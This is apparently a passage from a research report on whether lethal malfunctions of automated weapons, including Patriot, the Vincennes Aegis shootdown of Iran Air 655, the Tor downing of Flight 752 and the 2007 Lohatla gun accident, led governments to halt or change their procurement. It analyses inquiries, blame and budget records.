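# Whether lethal malfunctions of automated weapons have halted or changed their procurement

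## What automated weapons are and what it means to halt or change their purchase

An automated weapon carries out by itself some of the steps of finding, classifying, aiming at or firing on a target. Examples include air-defence missile batteries, the rapid-fire guns that protect ships and bases, homing torpedoes and mines. Most of these are older than modern AI. The U.S. Army described its Patriot missile system in a 1987 field manual as the first American air-defence weapon to be "fully automated, software-driven".

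Automated weapons have killed their own operators, allied aircrew and airline passengers. Each time, the government that owned the weapon had to decide whether to keep buying it, change it or give it up. Those decisions interest people who study procurement (how a government funds, orders, upgrades and replaces weapons). They also interest people who argue about AI, some of whom expect governments to act after a "warning shot", an accident serious enough to show a danger but small enough to leave time to respond.

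"Autonomous weapon" has no settled meaning, as Noah Tan points out in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026). The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which the White House has since told the Pentagon to review, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human input. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets that an operator has selected. The directive does not cover mines, but they are automated weapons in a broader sense because they detect targets and fire on their own.

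### An engagement, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a missile battery guards an airfield. It has a radar, a few launchers and a van where a small crew watches screens. An object appears at the edge of the radar's range.

The battery's radar first detects an object as a series of echoes. The computer joins these into a track, which is a running estimate of the object's position, altitude, speed and course. The crew in the van sees the track as a symbol on a screen and never sees the object itself.

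Next the computer classifies the track by comparing its movement with stored rules. An object falling steeply at great speed is probably a ballistic missile, and a slower, level one is probably an aircraft. People can add information the radar lacks, such as a flight schedule or a call from another unit. John Hawley, a psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for some 35 years, calls such rules "brittle". They work in clear cases but fail in odd or ambiguous ones, which the crew has to judge if it has the time and skill (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*).

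Part of classifying an aircraft is working out whose it is. Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a coded radio exchange that aircraft use to show they are friendly. The battery sends a signal towards the aircraft, a radio on board (a transponder) answers automatically, and the answer produces a coded symbol on the radar scope, according to the U.S. Navy training chapter *Identification Equipment*.

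IFF can positively identify only friends, as Asia Times notes. An aircraft that does not answer may be an enemy, or a friend whose transponder is broken or switched off. Pilots sometimes switch the transponder off so that enemies cannot detect its signals and find the aircraft, according to Breaking Defense's *Just Like Top Gun* (2020). An IFF manufacturer's representative told the magazine that a crew now needs both a "lack of friendly" and a "positive hostile" before it engages. An airliner cannot show that it is harmless by answering in Mode 5, the current American code, because Mode 5 is for military use only, according to *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, by the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E. The Pentagon ordered all its systems to convert to Mode 5 by June 2020. The previous code, Mode 4, dated from the 1960s and changed once a day, while Mode 5 changes every few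 seconds.

A person's role in the decision to fire depends on the weapon's mode. In semi-automatic mode, the weapon fires only after a person authorises it, which engineers call having a person "in the loop". In automatic mode, the weapon fires unless a person stops it, so a missile launches if the crew hesitates. Engineers call this having a person "on the loop". Patriot has both modes, and its crew can abort a missile in flight.

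Automatic mode exists because some targets leave no time for manual operation. Hawley, who is not enthusiastic about automatic mode, accepts that a ballistic missile arrives too fast for a person to work through each step, and that a large salvo could overwhelm a crew that tried.

Humans have less control than the two modes suggest. According to the Army's manual, Patriot has a separate setting for whether targets are identified automatically or manually. A crew can therefore control firing while the computer identifies the target as hostile. Slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) say that one officer in the Patriot van identifies the target and decides, and an assistant fires. But an officer who cannot independently check the computer's identification has little to decide. Hawley goes further, arguing that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is fully automated in practice, whichever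 mode is selected.

The setting also depends on policy as much as engineering. Tan cites the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company says an operator makes the final decision on each strike. An army can switch a weapon like that from one mode to the other by order, without modifying it.

### Four kinds of failure

The Department of Defense defines failure broadly, and its list of causes includes human error, poor interaction between person and machine, malfunctions, coding mistakes, jamming, decoys and surprise on the battlefield. "Malfunction" is a narrower term for a failure of hardware, software or a display to do what its users needed, and it excludes a crew's error with equipment that worked. The accidents involve four kinds of failure, and this report considers all of them.

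A **mechanical fault** is the simplest. A part jams or breaks, and the weapon fires, or points, where nobody told it to.

In a **wrong classification by software**, every part works, but the computer gives the wrong label to something the radar has detected or appears to have detected. For example, it may label an aircraft as a missile.

A **crew misled by a display** may get the wrong idea even though the computer has the right data, because the screen shows it in a way that a tired or frightened person misreads. People often dispute afterwards whether this was a malfunction or the crew's error. By the definition above, it is a malfunction if the display did not give the crew what they needed.

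The last is a **failure to fire when needed**. The battery does not fire at an enemy missile, and the missile kills people the battery was there to protect.

These differences affect what a government is likely to buy next. It can repair a broken part, or respond to a wrong label with new software or a rule that a person must check. If investigators conclude that the display was adequate and the crew misread it, the government may see nothing in the weapon to fix. A failure to fire, unlike the other failures, is a reason to seek quicker reactions and perhaps more automation. No setting removes the risks of both unintended attacks and failures to fire, because the only way to guarantee that a battery never kills a friendly pilot is to stop it from firing at all. The Department of Defense concedes this by defining minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while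 still doing the job.

### The life of a weapon programme

American procedure serves as the model here because it is well documented, though not every country buys weapons the same way. *Defense Acquisitions* (Schwartz, 2014), a guide for Congress, describes the basic stages.

A programme starts from a requirement, which is something the armed forces need to be able to do. Officials can sometimes meet it without buying anything, by changing doctrine, training or organisation. If they decide on a new weapon, they need a budget for it, and the programme then needs approval at three milestones. Milestone A starts work on the technology, Milestone B starts full engineering development, and Milestone C starts production. The maker first builds a small number for the armed forces to test in realistic conditions, and large orders follow if the tests go well enough. In the long final phase, the forces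 use the weapon, maintain it and eventually retire it. The National Research Council's *Industrial Methods for the Effective Development and Testing of Defense Systems* (2012) counts improvement as part of this phase, so an upgrade does not in itself show that anything went wrong.

In the American budget, "procurement" has the narrow sense of money for buying finished items, and large programmes usually reach that stage only after Milestone C, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023). Judging what an accident changed requires the wider sense, which includes upgrades and replacements.

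The costliest American weapons programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by GAO, Congress's auditor. GAO expects that figure to rise, although the Pentagon adopted a strategy in November 2025 meant to speed up the process. Patriot is an extreme case. The Army first developed the concept in 1961, according to *Patriot*, a profile by the Washington research institute CSIS, and the system reached the troops in January 1984, according to Hawley.

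What an accident can change therefore depends heavily on when it happens. In development, a bad test can in principle force a redesign or end the programme before any unit depends on the weapon. Hawley doubts that there is much room for this even then. He writes that most serious evaluation happens in formal tests just before a milestone, when the design is nearly complete and there is rarely time or money to rethink it. He calls the process an "irreversible waterfall". During production, an accident can delay the next order. Once the weapon is in service, the government has already paid for much of the fleet, crews have trained on it and war plans assume it.

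A government that had lost confidence in a weapon could still act then. Up to 70 per cent of the weapon's lifetime cost can fall in the final phase, and the government would still have to decide on the next software version, the next batch of missiles and a successor.

### Five outcomes and the evidence for them

What a government did after an accident falls under one or more of five headings.

| Outcome | What the government does | Where it shows |
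|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Ends development or purchase for good | Budget line drops to zero and stays there; terminated contracts |
| Suspension | Stops use, firing or purchase for a time | Dated orders to stop and to resume; a gap in orders or deliveries |
| Redesign | Changes the hardware, software or displays | Upgrade contracts, development funds, later test reports |
| Change of use | Issues new operating rules, training or authority to fire, and leaves the weapon as it was | Manuals, rules of engagement, training courses |
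| Continuation without change | Buys and uses the weapon as before | New orders, a steady or growing fleet, no sign of new rules or a new design |

One accident can lead to several of these outcomes. A government might stop firing a gun for some months, fit a new part, rewrite the drill and then order more guns. It has then altered the weapon and continued buying it. Cancellation and suspension look the same at first and can be distinguished only by checking the budgets of later years.

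Budgets are the best evidence of whether purchases stopped or changed, but they can mislead. Congress pays for weapons through named accounts. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* shows that one of them, Missile Procurement, Air Force, got $2.1 billion of the $136.5 billion in regular procurement funds for 2021. If a weapon's procurement line continues for years after an accident, that is strong evidence that the accident did not end its purchase. But research and maintenance have their own accounts, and if the Pentagon pays for a repair out of those, the repair won't appear in the procurement line. A search confined to purchases would then miss the redesign and suggest that the program continued unchanged.

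Fleet and customer numbers show whether malfunctions deterred other buyers. CSIS counts eighteen countries that operate Patriot. That figure is good evidence of demand, but it doesn't show which version each country has.

An inquiry's recommendations are weak evidence of what happened later. Test reports are better evidence because testers check whether earlier recommendations were followed. In one review of Patriot, DOT&E found that the Army had satisfactorily dealt with 15 of 25 earlier recommendations. Manuals show how an army means its crews to use a weapon, but crews may come to use it differently. Hawley recalls that when Patriot entered service, crews were instructed not to use automatic mode, and that the Army came to rely on that mode after the 1991 Gulf War.

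Even a clear cancellation may not be the result of an accident, since governments abandon weapons for many other reasons. GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026) reports that since 1990 the Pentagon's costliest programmes have wasted billions of dollars while often failing to deliver anything usable. A weapon that is late, over budget and dangerous may be cancelled because of the delays and cost rather than the danger. An accident should count as the cause only if there is some evidence that the decision-makers gave it weight.

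### Which accidents count, and which are missing

An accident counts as a case if an automated weapon killed people its users did not mean to kill, or if people died because it failed to fire. Enough of the later purchasing record must also be public to follow. The comparison also includes programmes that governments cancelled or suspended, whether or not anyone died, because they show what it takes to stop a purchase.

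The result is a collection of known cases, not a representative sample, so it can't be used to calculate how often accidents lead to cancellation. Armed forces hold some inquiries in secret and never report some accidents. An accident that kills airline passengers or an ally's pilots is hard to hide, but one that kills a gun crew on a training range in a closed country may leave no public record. A quiet decision to stop buying the gun may leave none either. Any explanation of the pattern has to account for this selection bias, because the missing cases could be cancellations as easily as continued purchases.

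The purchasing record is also incomplete. GAO leaves some programmes out of its detailed assessments because they are classified. It also dropped two weapons from its 2026 assessments because the Pentagon had cancelled them, so a programme can disappear from the series just when a reader would want to know why it was cancelled. For fiscal 2024, the Pentagon did not issue its usual comprehensive set of cost reports on major programmes.

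Near misses are the hardest incidents to find. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of Patriot "close calls" with friendly aircraft in 1991, and says that crews in later operational tests still had the kinds of incident that killed allied and American aircrew in 2003. He knew of these incidents because he had worked on the system for decades.

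## How inquiries divide blame between crew and machine

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser carried Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to computers and missiles and can track several hundred aircraft and ships at once. Aegis records its radar data, so investigators could compare what the crew had believed with what the system had measured.

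The tapes show an airliner climbing steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it. But Roberts (1992) points out in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* that five people at separate consoles described it as descending towards the ship. Whether the crew or the machine failed has been disputed ever since.

### From the gunfight to the missiles

The main record is Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry, which the Department of Defense released with his superiors' comments as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

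The Vincennes was fighting Iranian speedboats before the airliner took off. The boats had been challenging merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and at 06:15 one of them fired towards the cruiser's helicopter. The captain, Will Rogers, went after them. The Navy historian Cox (2018) writes in *The Fog of War* that Rogers crossed into Iranian waters against standing orders, and that the admiral who gave him permission to shoot did not know he had done so. The cruiser opened fire at 06:43.

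Flight 655 took off at 06:47, 27 minutes late, from an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's radar picked it up at 47 nautical miles. Its transponder was sending a Mode III code, which airliners use but Iranian military aircraft sometimes sent too. An operator labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy". A sailor checked the airline timetable and failed to find the flight. Cox attributes this partly to the dark room, a difference in time zones and the late departure.

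The crew began radio warnings at 06:49 and got no answer. Cox counts seven on the military distress frequency, three on the international one and none on air traffic control frequencies. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the distress channel because he was busy with the climb and two sets of controllers.

At 06:50 the operator responsible for identification reported a Mode II reply, code 1100. Only military aircraft use Mode II, and the ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14 fighters used that code. The reading was almost certainly false. The operator's IFF console picked up replies from one area at a time, which he had to move by hand. He had set it over Bandar Abbas and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. The reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the weather that day was carrying radio signals unusually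 far. The main Aegis computers never recorded a Mode II reply from Flight 655. But people throughout the control room had heard "F-14", and somebody attached the label to the track on the large screen.

In the same minute, a shell jammed in the forward gun. An officer put the ship into a hard turn at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell off the consoles. At 06:51 the officer advising Rogers on air defence told the admiral's staff that an F-14 was approaching and that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away. Another officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard.

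When the aircraft passed the 20-mile point at 06:52, Rogers held his fire because the ship had detected none of the radar signals a fighter might give off. At about 15 miles, the petty officer who coordinated track information began calling out that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. It was still climbing, at about 12,000 feet and 380 knots.

Aegis was in semi-automatic mode, and Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54. Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, eight miles from the ship. Fogarty estimated that Rogers had 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought Rogers effectively had less than a minute, because he was watching the speedboats for most of that time.

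### What Fogarty blamed

Fogarty was assigned the inquiry on the day of the shootdown, held hearings from 13 to 19 July and reported on 28 July. Navy engineers in Virginia read the tapes for him and found that the airliner had climbed continuously, sent only its Mode III code and stayed inside its 20-mile-wide air corridor, about three miles from the centre.

The crew's radio warnings make their belief that the airliner was diving even stranger. The warnings gave its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, then 10,000, which matches the tapes. Sailors in the control room were therefore reading correct altitudes to the airliner about a minute before others nearby reported a dive. Another crewman clearly remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the tapes record that figure 33 seconds after the missile hit, as the airliner fell.

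Fogarty attributed most of what went wrong to people under stress. The identification operator had matched a reply to the wrong aircraft, and the petty officer had called out a descent that his own screen contradicted. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that a man convinced he was watching an attack had unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Fogarty also allowed that the petty officer might simply have confused altitude with range, which was falling. Crist also faulted the air-defence adviser, who passed the reports to Rogers without checking his own readout.

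Fogarty wrote that Aegis performed excellently and "functioned as designed". If Rogers had relied only on its data, he might not have fired. *Aegis Malfunctioned a Month Before Iran Air Disaster* (Los Angeles Times, July 1988) reported that the ship's radar had worked below standard for at least 16 days before sailors repaired it on 6 June, but Fogarty found no maintenance fault that contributed to the shootdown.

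He nevertheless asked the Navy to look again at parts of the design. He wanted an option to show altitude on the large screens, an IFF listening area that automatically followed the selected aircraft, and an explanation of why an overloaded voice circuit had performed poorly. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called such changes "refinements" and proposed showing whether an aircraft was "ascending" or "descending". After trying a mock-up of the control room, he also thought a captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest.

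Fogarty's most damaging remark about the machinery is in a part of his report on commercial flights. He wrote that the Navy's tools for telling friend from foe were designed mainly for the open ocean, and that its weapons "can reach further and often react more quickly than sensors can evaluate". This describes a mismatch between weapons and sensors in waters where the Navy was using them every day, but he did not turn it into a finding of fault.

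Nobody was disciplined. Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. Crist sent the air-defence adviser a letter of censure that was meant to stay private and not affect his career. Crowe objected that the letter could not stay private after so much publicity and that the officer was not culpable, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had it withdrawn. Rogers later received the Legion of Merit.

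Crowe argued that the mistakes had not been critical. Without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been "unidentified, assumed hostile", and an attacker might send a civilian code or fly along an airway. The reports of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision. Crowe thought Iran bore the main responsibility because it had let an airliner fly into a battle.

This reasoning clears both the crew and the machine, because if no single piece of information would have changed Rogers's mind, a better screen would not have changed it either. Crist was less sure, and thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". If he was right, the way the ship displayed altitude mattered a great deal.

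### The case against the display

"Functioned as designed" does not settle whether Aegis malfunctioned, because a design can itself mislead the people using it.

Captain Rogers and his senior officers sat facing four large screens that showed each track's position, course and speed but could not show its altitude in real time. To get the altitude, someone had to select the track and read a number off a small console display. The display showed only the current altitude, so to tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to compare the number with an earlier one from memory and be sure that both belonged to the same aircraft. Rogers said he left the small display to others because they were better trained to read it.

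Rogers and his crew may also have been talking about different aircraft. Aegis gives each track a number, which crews use to refer to it. The Vincennes first labeled Flight 655 as track 4474, while the frigate USS Sides, which shared data with the cruiser, labeled it 4131. The computers kept 4131 for the airliner and then reassigned 4474 to an American Navy jet far to the south-east. According to Cox, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, and somebody correctly told him that it was descending at 450 knots.

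Dotterway developed this explanation with help from Rogers and his crew in a 1992 Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*. According to Roberts's summary, Dotterway attributes the swap to Aegis itself and identifies the second aircraft as an A-6 attack jet descending towards its carrier. The crew would have had time to sort out the numbers on an ordinary day, but they had about 180 seconds.

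Fogarty's timeline gives some support to Dotterway's account. At 06:52 an operator on the Vincennes selected track 4474 for five seconds, when it was 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Flight 655 never reached that speed in level or climbing flight, but several of the crew remembered a speed of about 445 or 450 knots. Fogarty ruled out a confusion in which two aircraft shared the number 4131, but the confusion Dotterway describes involves 4474.

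The swap explains the speed better than the altitude. Many of the altitudes that the crew remembered were around 7,800 feet, well below the jet's altitude at 06:52, and the tapes contain another possible source for that figure. Nobody can check what Captain Rogers saw on his console, because investigators could not extract the display data for the consoles that he and his two main advisers used.

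The stress explanation also has a weakness. According to Rogers, whose memoir Roberts quotes, the Navy's medical team thought it "highly implausible" that five or more people, some with combat experience, would all misread their displays in the same way. Five psychologists who testified to Congress that October, relying on the official report, were much more willing to blame human judgement under stress and complex technology. Roberts does not try to resolve the disagreement.

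The Sides provides good evidence that a crew could have identified the aircraft correctly. Its captain, with a less advanced radar, noted that the aircraft was climbing gradually and emitting no fighter radar signals, and concluded that it was an airliner. He assumed the Vincennes had better information and did not share his conclusion. But his ship was not under fire, and the aircraft was not heading toward it. His success shows that the data were good enough for a calm crew, but a warship's display must also work for a crew under attack.

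The number swap remains unproven, but the display can be faulted without it. The IFF console kept monitoring the wrong place unless someone changed the location, and the large screens omitted the measurement that most clearly distinguished a departing airliner from an attacking fighter. Operators made mistakes with both of these design features.

### The promised changes and TADMUS

When Carlucci released the findings in August 1988, he promised that the Navy would modify the displays that showed approaching targets and give Aegis operators psychological tests for combat readiness, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

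The best-documented result is Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a research programme sponsored by the Office of Naval Technology. It aimed to help people decide well in stressful situations. Riffenburgh (1991), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Program Study*, warned against the common misunderstanding that it was meant to reduce the stress. The early test scenarios were set in the Middle East, with ambiguous aircraft approaching a ship in crowded waters. In one, a pilot heading for an American flagship claims over the distress frequency to be an Iraqi escaping from Iran.

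Researchers first tested experienced officers on existing displays. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System* that the officers confused track numbers, attached past events to the wrong track and remembered aircraft as descending when they had been climbing. They also clung to their first judgement of a threat after new data had come in. This strongly supports the case against the display, because these practised teams made the errors at issue on the Vincennes in a laboratory, with no gunfire and no jammed gun.

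The team then built a prototype display. It drew each aircraft's altitude and distance over time as a line, listed the evidence for and against treating the aircraft as a threat, and put an arrow beside the altitude to show whether the aircraft was climbing, level or descending.

Eight expert teams tried a prototype in a simulator. The researchers focused mainly on the captain and the tactical action officer, who runs the fight for the captain. Each team played four crowded peacekeeping scenarios, two with the prototype beside the usual displays and two without, in varied order. With the prototype, teams picked out significantly more of the important aircraft early and midway through a scenario, but not late, when the threats may have become obvious. They were also significantly more likely to defend themselves in time against an imminent threat, and they spent less time asking one another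 for basic data. The officers rated the prototype's usefulness at almost 6 out of 7.

These results are encouraging, but the experiment was small. Morrison and colleagues counted how often teams defended in time against real threats. They did not report how many harmless aircraft the teams wrongly shot at, with or without the prototype, though that outcome matters most here. The officers did think the list of evidence would help them avoid such mistakes. The researchers could not measure the effect of each part of the display separately, so the effect of the altitude arrow alone is unknown.

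The arrow is more useful as evidence of what the Navy had done since 1988. Morrison and colleagues called it a unique feature of their prototype and wrote that officers on conventional systems had to work out the trend themselves. So eight years after Crowe had suggested an indication of "ascending" or "descending", researchers working for the Navy did not regard such an indication as standard equipment.

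TADMUS was still at the research stage in 1999. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith describe a final experiment then under way. It was to compare eight six-person teams using ordinary simulated displays with eight that had the prototype display and special training. The prototype ran beside the simulator without exchanging data with it. A separate programme had already adapted some of the training for instructors on ships, but nothing in this record shows that the display itself had reached a warship by then, 11 years after the shootdown. Other upgrades may have brought some of its ideas aboard later, but the promise of modified displays is not evidence that they did.

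### Crew error and the decision to buy

A finding of crew error can keep an accident from affecting decisions about buying the weapon, even if no one intends it. Officials who want to change or stop a purchase need to point to a deficiency in the equipment. If the inquiry concludes that the equipment worked and the crew was at fault, the remedies fall to trainers, commanders and those who select crews, and the officials who buy the ships do not have to account for a defect.

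Most of Fogarty's recommendations concerned people and procedures. He asked for clearer radio warnings, different air routes, a reorganised control room on the Vincennes, and exercises with simulated airliners. Senator John McCain also spoke of additional training and said that when technology breaks down "it is often because of human error", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*. Senator Robert Byrd, the majority leader, questioned the mission, complaining that the Navy was using a billion-dollar cruiser to chase speedboats in "a lake".

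Time reported in August 1988 that cynics in Washington saw the early leaks about human error as an attempt to protect Aegis, which critics said the Navy had never tested adequately. A congressional aide told the magazine that the Navy "has to protect the Aegis" because its carrier groups could not survive without it. This suggests the Navy had a motive to protect the system, but the tapes independently support Fogarty's finding that the radar data were right.

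The purchasing record shows no retreat from Aegis cruisers. Congress authorised three for fiscal 1984, at about $1.1 billion each, according to Maritime Reporter (1983). A table in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Tomorrow's Fleet* (May 1988) lists three more for 1987 and four for 1988, with a fifth in brackets. The Navy requested none for fiscal 1989.

The table showing that cruiser purchases would stop in the first budget after the accident came out two months before the shootdown, so the accident cannot have caused the stop. The Navy was moving to a smaller Aegis ship, the Arleigh Burke destroyer, which it had begun buying in 1985. It bought between two and five of them every year from fiscal 1989, which began three months after Flight 655, to fiscal 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy DDG-51 and DDG-1000 Destroyer Programs* (2021). That comes to at least 34 ships.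 The total had reached 94 by fiscal 2024, USNI News reports, and the Navy requested two more for 2025, the budget year in which another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, shot down an American fighter by mistake.

In the summer of 1988, the Navy put off sending another Aegis cruiser, the Mobile Bay, to relieve the Vincennes. Military sources linked the delay, which looks like a suspension, to the coming ceasefire between Iran and Iraq, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Won’t Replace Vincennes in Gulf With Another of Its Aegis Cruisers*. The Vincennes was to stay until September.

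The Navy kept buying Aegis at much the same pace, but it is harder to show that Fogarty's finding was the reason. The destroyers were already planned, the carriers depended on Aegis, and an inquiry that called the display defective would more likely have led to new screens than to fewer ships. Fogarty and Crowe both asked for changes to Aegis, but the finding made those changes optional. Because the display had "functioned as designed", the Navy could put off changing it during years of research and go on ordering ships.

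### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

Iran treated the crew very differently after a similar accident. On 8 January 2020 a Revolutionary Guard air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected a counterattack, but it had left its airspace open to airliners. Iran denied responsibility for three days.

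The unit had a Tor, a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radar and short-range missiles. Iran's civil aviation investigators reported that the crew had not realigned the radar with north after moving the vehicle, which left its bearings wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore looked like something approaching Tehran from the south-west. The operator could not reach his command centre and fired two missiles without the required authorisation.

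The investigators treated the misalignment as human error, but, as with the Vincennes, the design could also be at fault. A crew that moves a mobile launcher during an alert will sometimes skip a step, and a designer can plan for that. If the Tor gave no warning that its bearings were badly wrong, the accident was partly a malfunction, but if it did, the case against the crew is much stronger. The airliner's flight path was known, so in principle even a simple comparison with other radars would have exposed the error.

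In 2023 an Iranian military court sentenced the commander of the Tor unit to ten years in prison and nine other members of the armed forces to between one and three years. Relatives of the dead rejected the trial, arguing that it shielded more senior officials. Although the United States had excused its crew and Iran imprisoned members of its own, both governments attributed the shootdowns mainly to how people had used the weapons.

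The effect on Iran's purchases is much less clear than in the American case. Iran ordered 29 Tor systems from Russia in 2005 and received them within about two years, so by 2020 it had no deliveries left to stop. It publishes no itemised accounts, like the American shipbuilding budget, that would show what it later spent on repairs, upgrades or replacements. Iran announced no cancellation or redesign of the Tor in response to the accident. This is consistent with the finding of crew error having protected the Tor from such changes, but Iran would also have announced nothing if it had quietly modified the system or had never considered buying more.

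## Automatic guns and torpedoes that were repaired and returned to service

A 2007 accident in South Africa is a better test of whether a malfunction can stop a weapon's use or purchase than the two airliner shootdowns, which investigators blamed mainly on the crews. In the South African case, investigators blamed the gun and identified the part that had broken.

### The accident at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007 an air-defence battery of the South African Army was training at the Lohatla combat training centre in the Northern Cape. It had eight Oerlikon GDF Mk 5 guns, which are twin-barrelled 35mm anti-aircraft guns. Defence minister Mosiuoa Lekota described the accident to the National Assembly in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007).

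The guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, facing ground targets up to two kilometres away. Another battery had done the same exercise two days earlier and fired 500 to 800 rounds from each gun without trouble. It was the first day with live ammunition for the soldiers on the range that morning.

Soon after firing began, the gun at the far right of the row stopped. Technicians repaired it while the others kept firing, which Lekota said was normal drill. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung all the way to the left and fired a burst from one barrel down the row. The shells hit the neighbouring gun and killed or injured soldiers at the guns beyond it. Five men and four women died.

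Accounts differ on how many shots the gun fired and how quickly. Lekota's written statement gives 15 to 20 shots in under a second. The Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) attributes to him the same count in one-eighth of a second, while Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) gives eight shells in two seconds. One barrel fires about 550 rounds a minute, or about one every eighth of a second. At that rate, 15 to 20 shots would take around two seconds, and eight would take a little less than one. The reports may have attached the wrong times to the two counts. On any of these figures, the burst was too short for anyone to stop it.

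Sources also differ on the number of injured. Early reports and the Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008) gave 14. Lekota and reports of the official findings gave 15, so 15 is probably right.

### The broken pin

People often retell the accident as the story of a robot out of control. The day after it happened, the news site IOL reported that the gun had turned through 360 degrees, spraying shells, while an officer tried to shut it down. IOL said she failed because a "computer gremlin" had taken over. The blog Lemonodor (2007) repeated the story, and on 23 October Democracy Now!'s *Robotic Gun Kills Nine South African Soldiers* (2007) still described the cannon as "robotic".

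There were reasons to suspect the software. Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on upgrades to the army's air-defence artillery in the mid-1990s, told ITWeb, a South African technology news site, that he had seen a gun go out of control several times in firing trials. The testers put up two steel poles with a rope between them to stop the gun from swinging, but it eventually knocked them down. Young had also heard that Oerlikon, the original manufacturer, had warned that the gun was not designed for fully automatic control.

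The army appointed a board of inquiry under a retired general, Johan Jooste, and the police investigated separately. Engelbrecht reported that both concluded that neither software nor human negligence had caused the accident. After a ministerial briefing, *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reported that the board had traced the accident to a mechanical failure on gun number 124, in which the connection between a selector lever and the traverse gearbox had broken.

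The traverse gearbox turns the gun from side to side. A lever selects hand or motor drive, and a pin appears to have connected the lever to the gearbox. Once the pin sheared, the lever may no longer have controlled which drive was engaged, so the motor could have turned a gun that its crew had set to manual. This is only a plausible reconstruction, because Semono, in reporting the findings, identified the broken part but did not explain how it caused the swing.

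The manual setting is also evidence against the robot story. According to Lekota, the GDF has an "electric" mode, in which a computer keeps the moving barrels inside preset boundaries, and a manual mode, in which the crew aims the gun and then clamps the barrels in place. All eight guns were on manual that day, so no computer was choosing targets or keeping the barrels within boundaries. Why the clamp did not hold remains unexplained.

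Lohatla is therefore poor evidence about the dangers of letting a machine choose what to shoot, and better evidence about the risk, which automated guns share with many other machines, of powerful machinery moving and firing when nobody wants it to.

### End-stops and the earlier failure abroad

Young did not accept that nobody had been negligent. He told Engelbrecht that, according to his information, the gun's end-stops were not in place. An end-stop is a physical barrier that keeps a gun from turning outside a permitted arc. Young said the end-stops would also have cut off the mounting's electrical and hydraulic systems, and that fitting end-stops should be standard safety procedure.

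Young's objection is compatible with the board's finding, because a pin can break on a gun that also lacks stops. The board's own figures give him some support. When the army inspected its 48 guns of this type, ten had sheared pins, but only gun 124 is known to have fired on the guns beside it. A disaster therefore probably required something else to fail or be missing as well. But Young was not on the board, and no published finding confirms that the stops were absent.

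The board also criticised the manufacturer. It found that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country and that the manufacturer had neither told South Africa nor explained how to correct the fault or maintain the part. Lekota said nobody knew whether the earlier failure had killed anyone, and he would not name the manufacturer.

The charge is serious because a warning might have led the army to check its pins years earlier. Oerlikon could have argued, however, that it was not responsible for guns that others had modified. South Africa bought 169 of the guns from the company in 1963 and upgraded 48 to the Mk 5 standard in 1990, according to Engineering News' *SA air defence artillery to be upgraded by German group*. The country was then under an arms embargo, and ITWeb reported that Oerlikon played no part in the upgrade. Still, the failure of a similar pin abroad suggests that the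 weakness was in the original design.

Nobody appears to have tested the argument in court. In January 2008 Lekota said he had not decided whether to act against the manufacturer and still had to brief the Cabinet. The police had sent their file to the public prosecutor, and Engelbrecht expected the prosecutor to order an inquest, a public hearing into whether anyone was to blame. No inquest finding, prosecution or settlement with the manufacturer has come to light since.

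The board's report was secret, which made the matter harder to pursue. Pieter Groenewald, an opposition politician, demanded its release so that Parliament could judge whether the board's conclusions were correct. The minister's spokesman told the Mail & Guardian that the government was unlikely to publish all of it.

### What happened to the 48 guns

The army at first suspended firing of all its 35mm anti-aircraft weapons until it knew the cause, according to a ministerial reply recorded by the People's Assembly, a website that follows South Africa's Parliament. By January 2008 it had withdrawn the 48 guns from use. The board wanted every gun inspected and maintained before soldiers trained with it again, and training was to go ahead without live ammunition.

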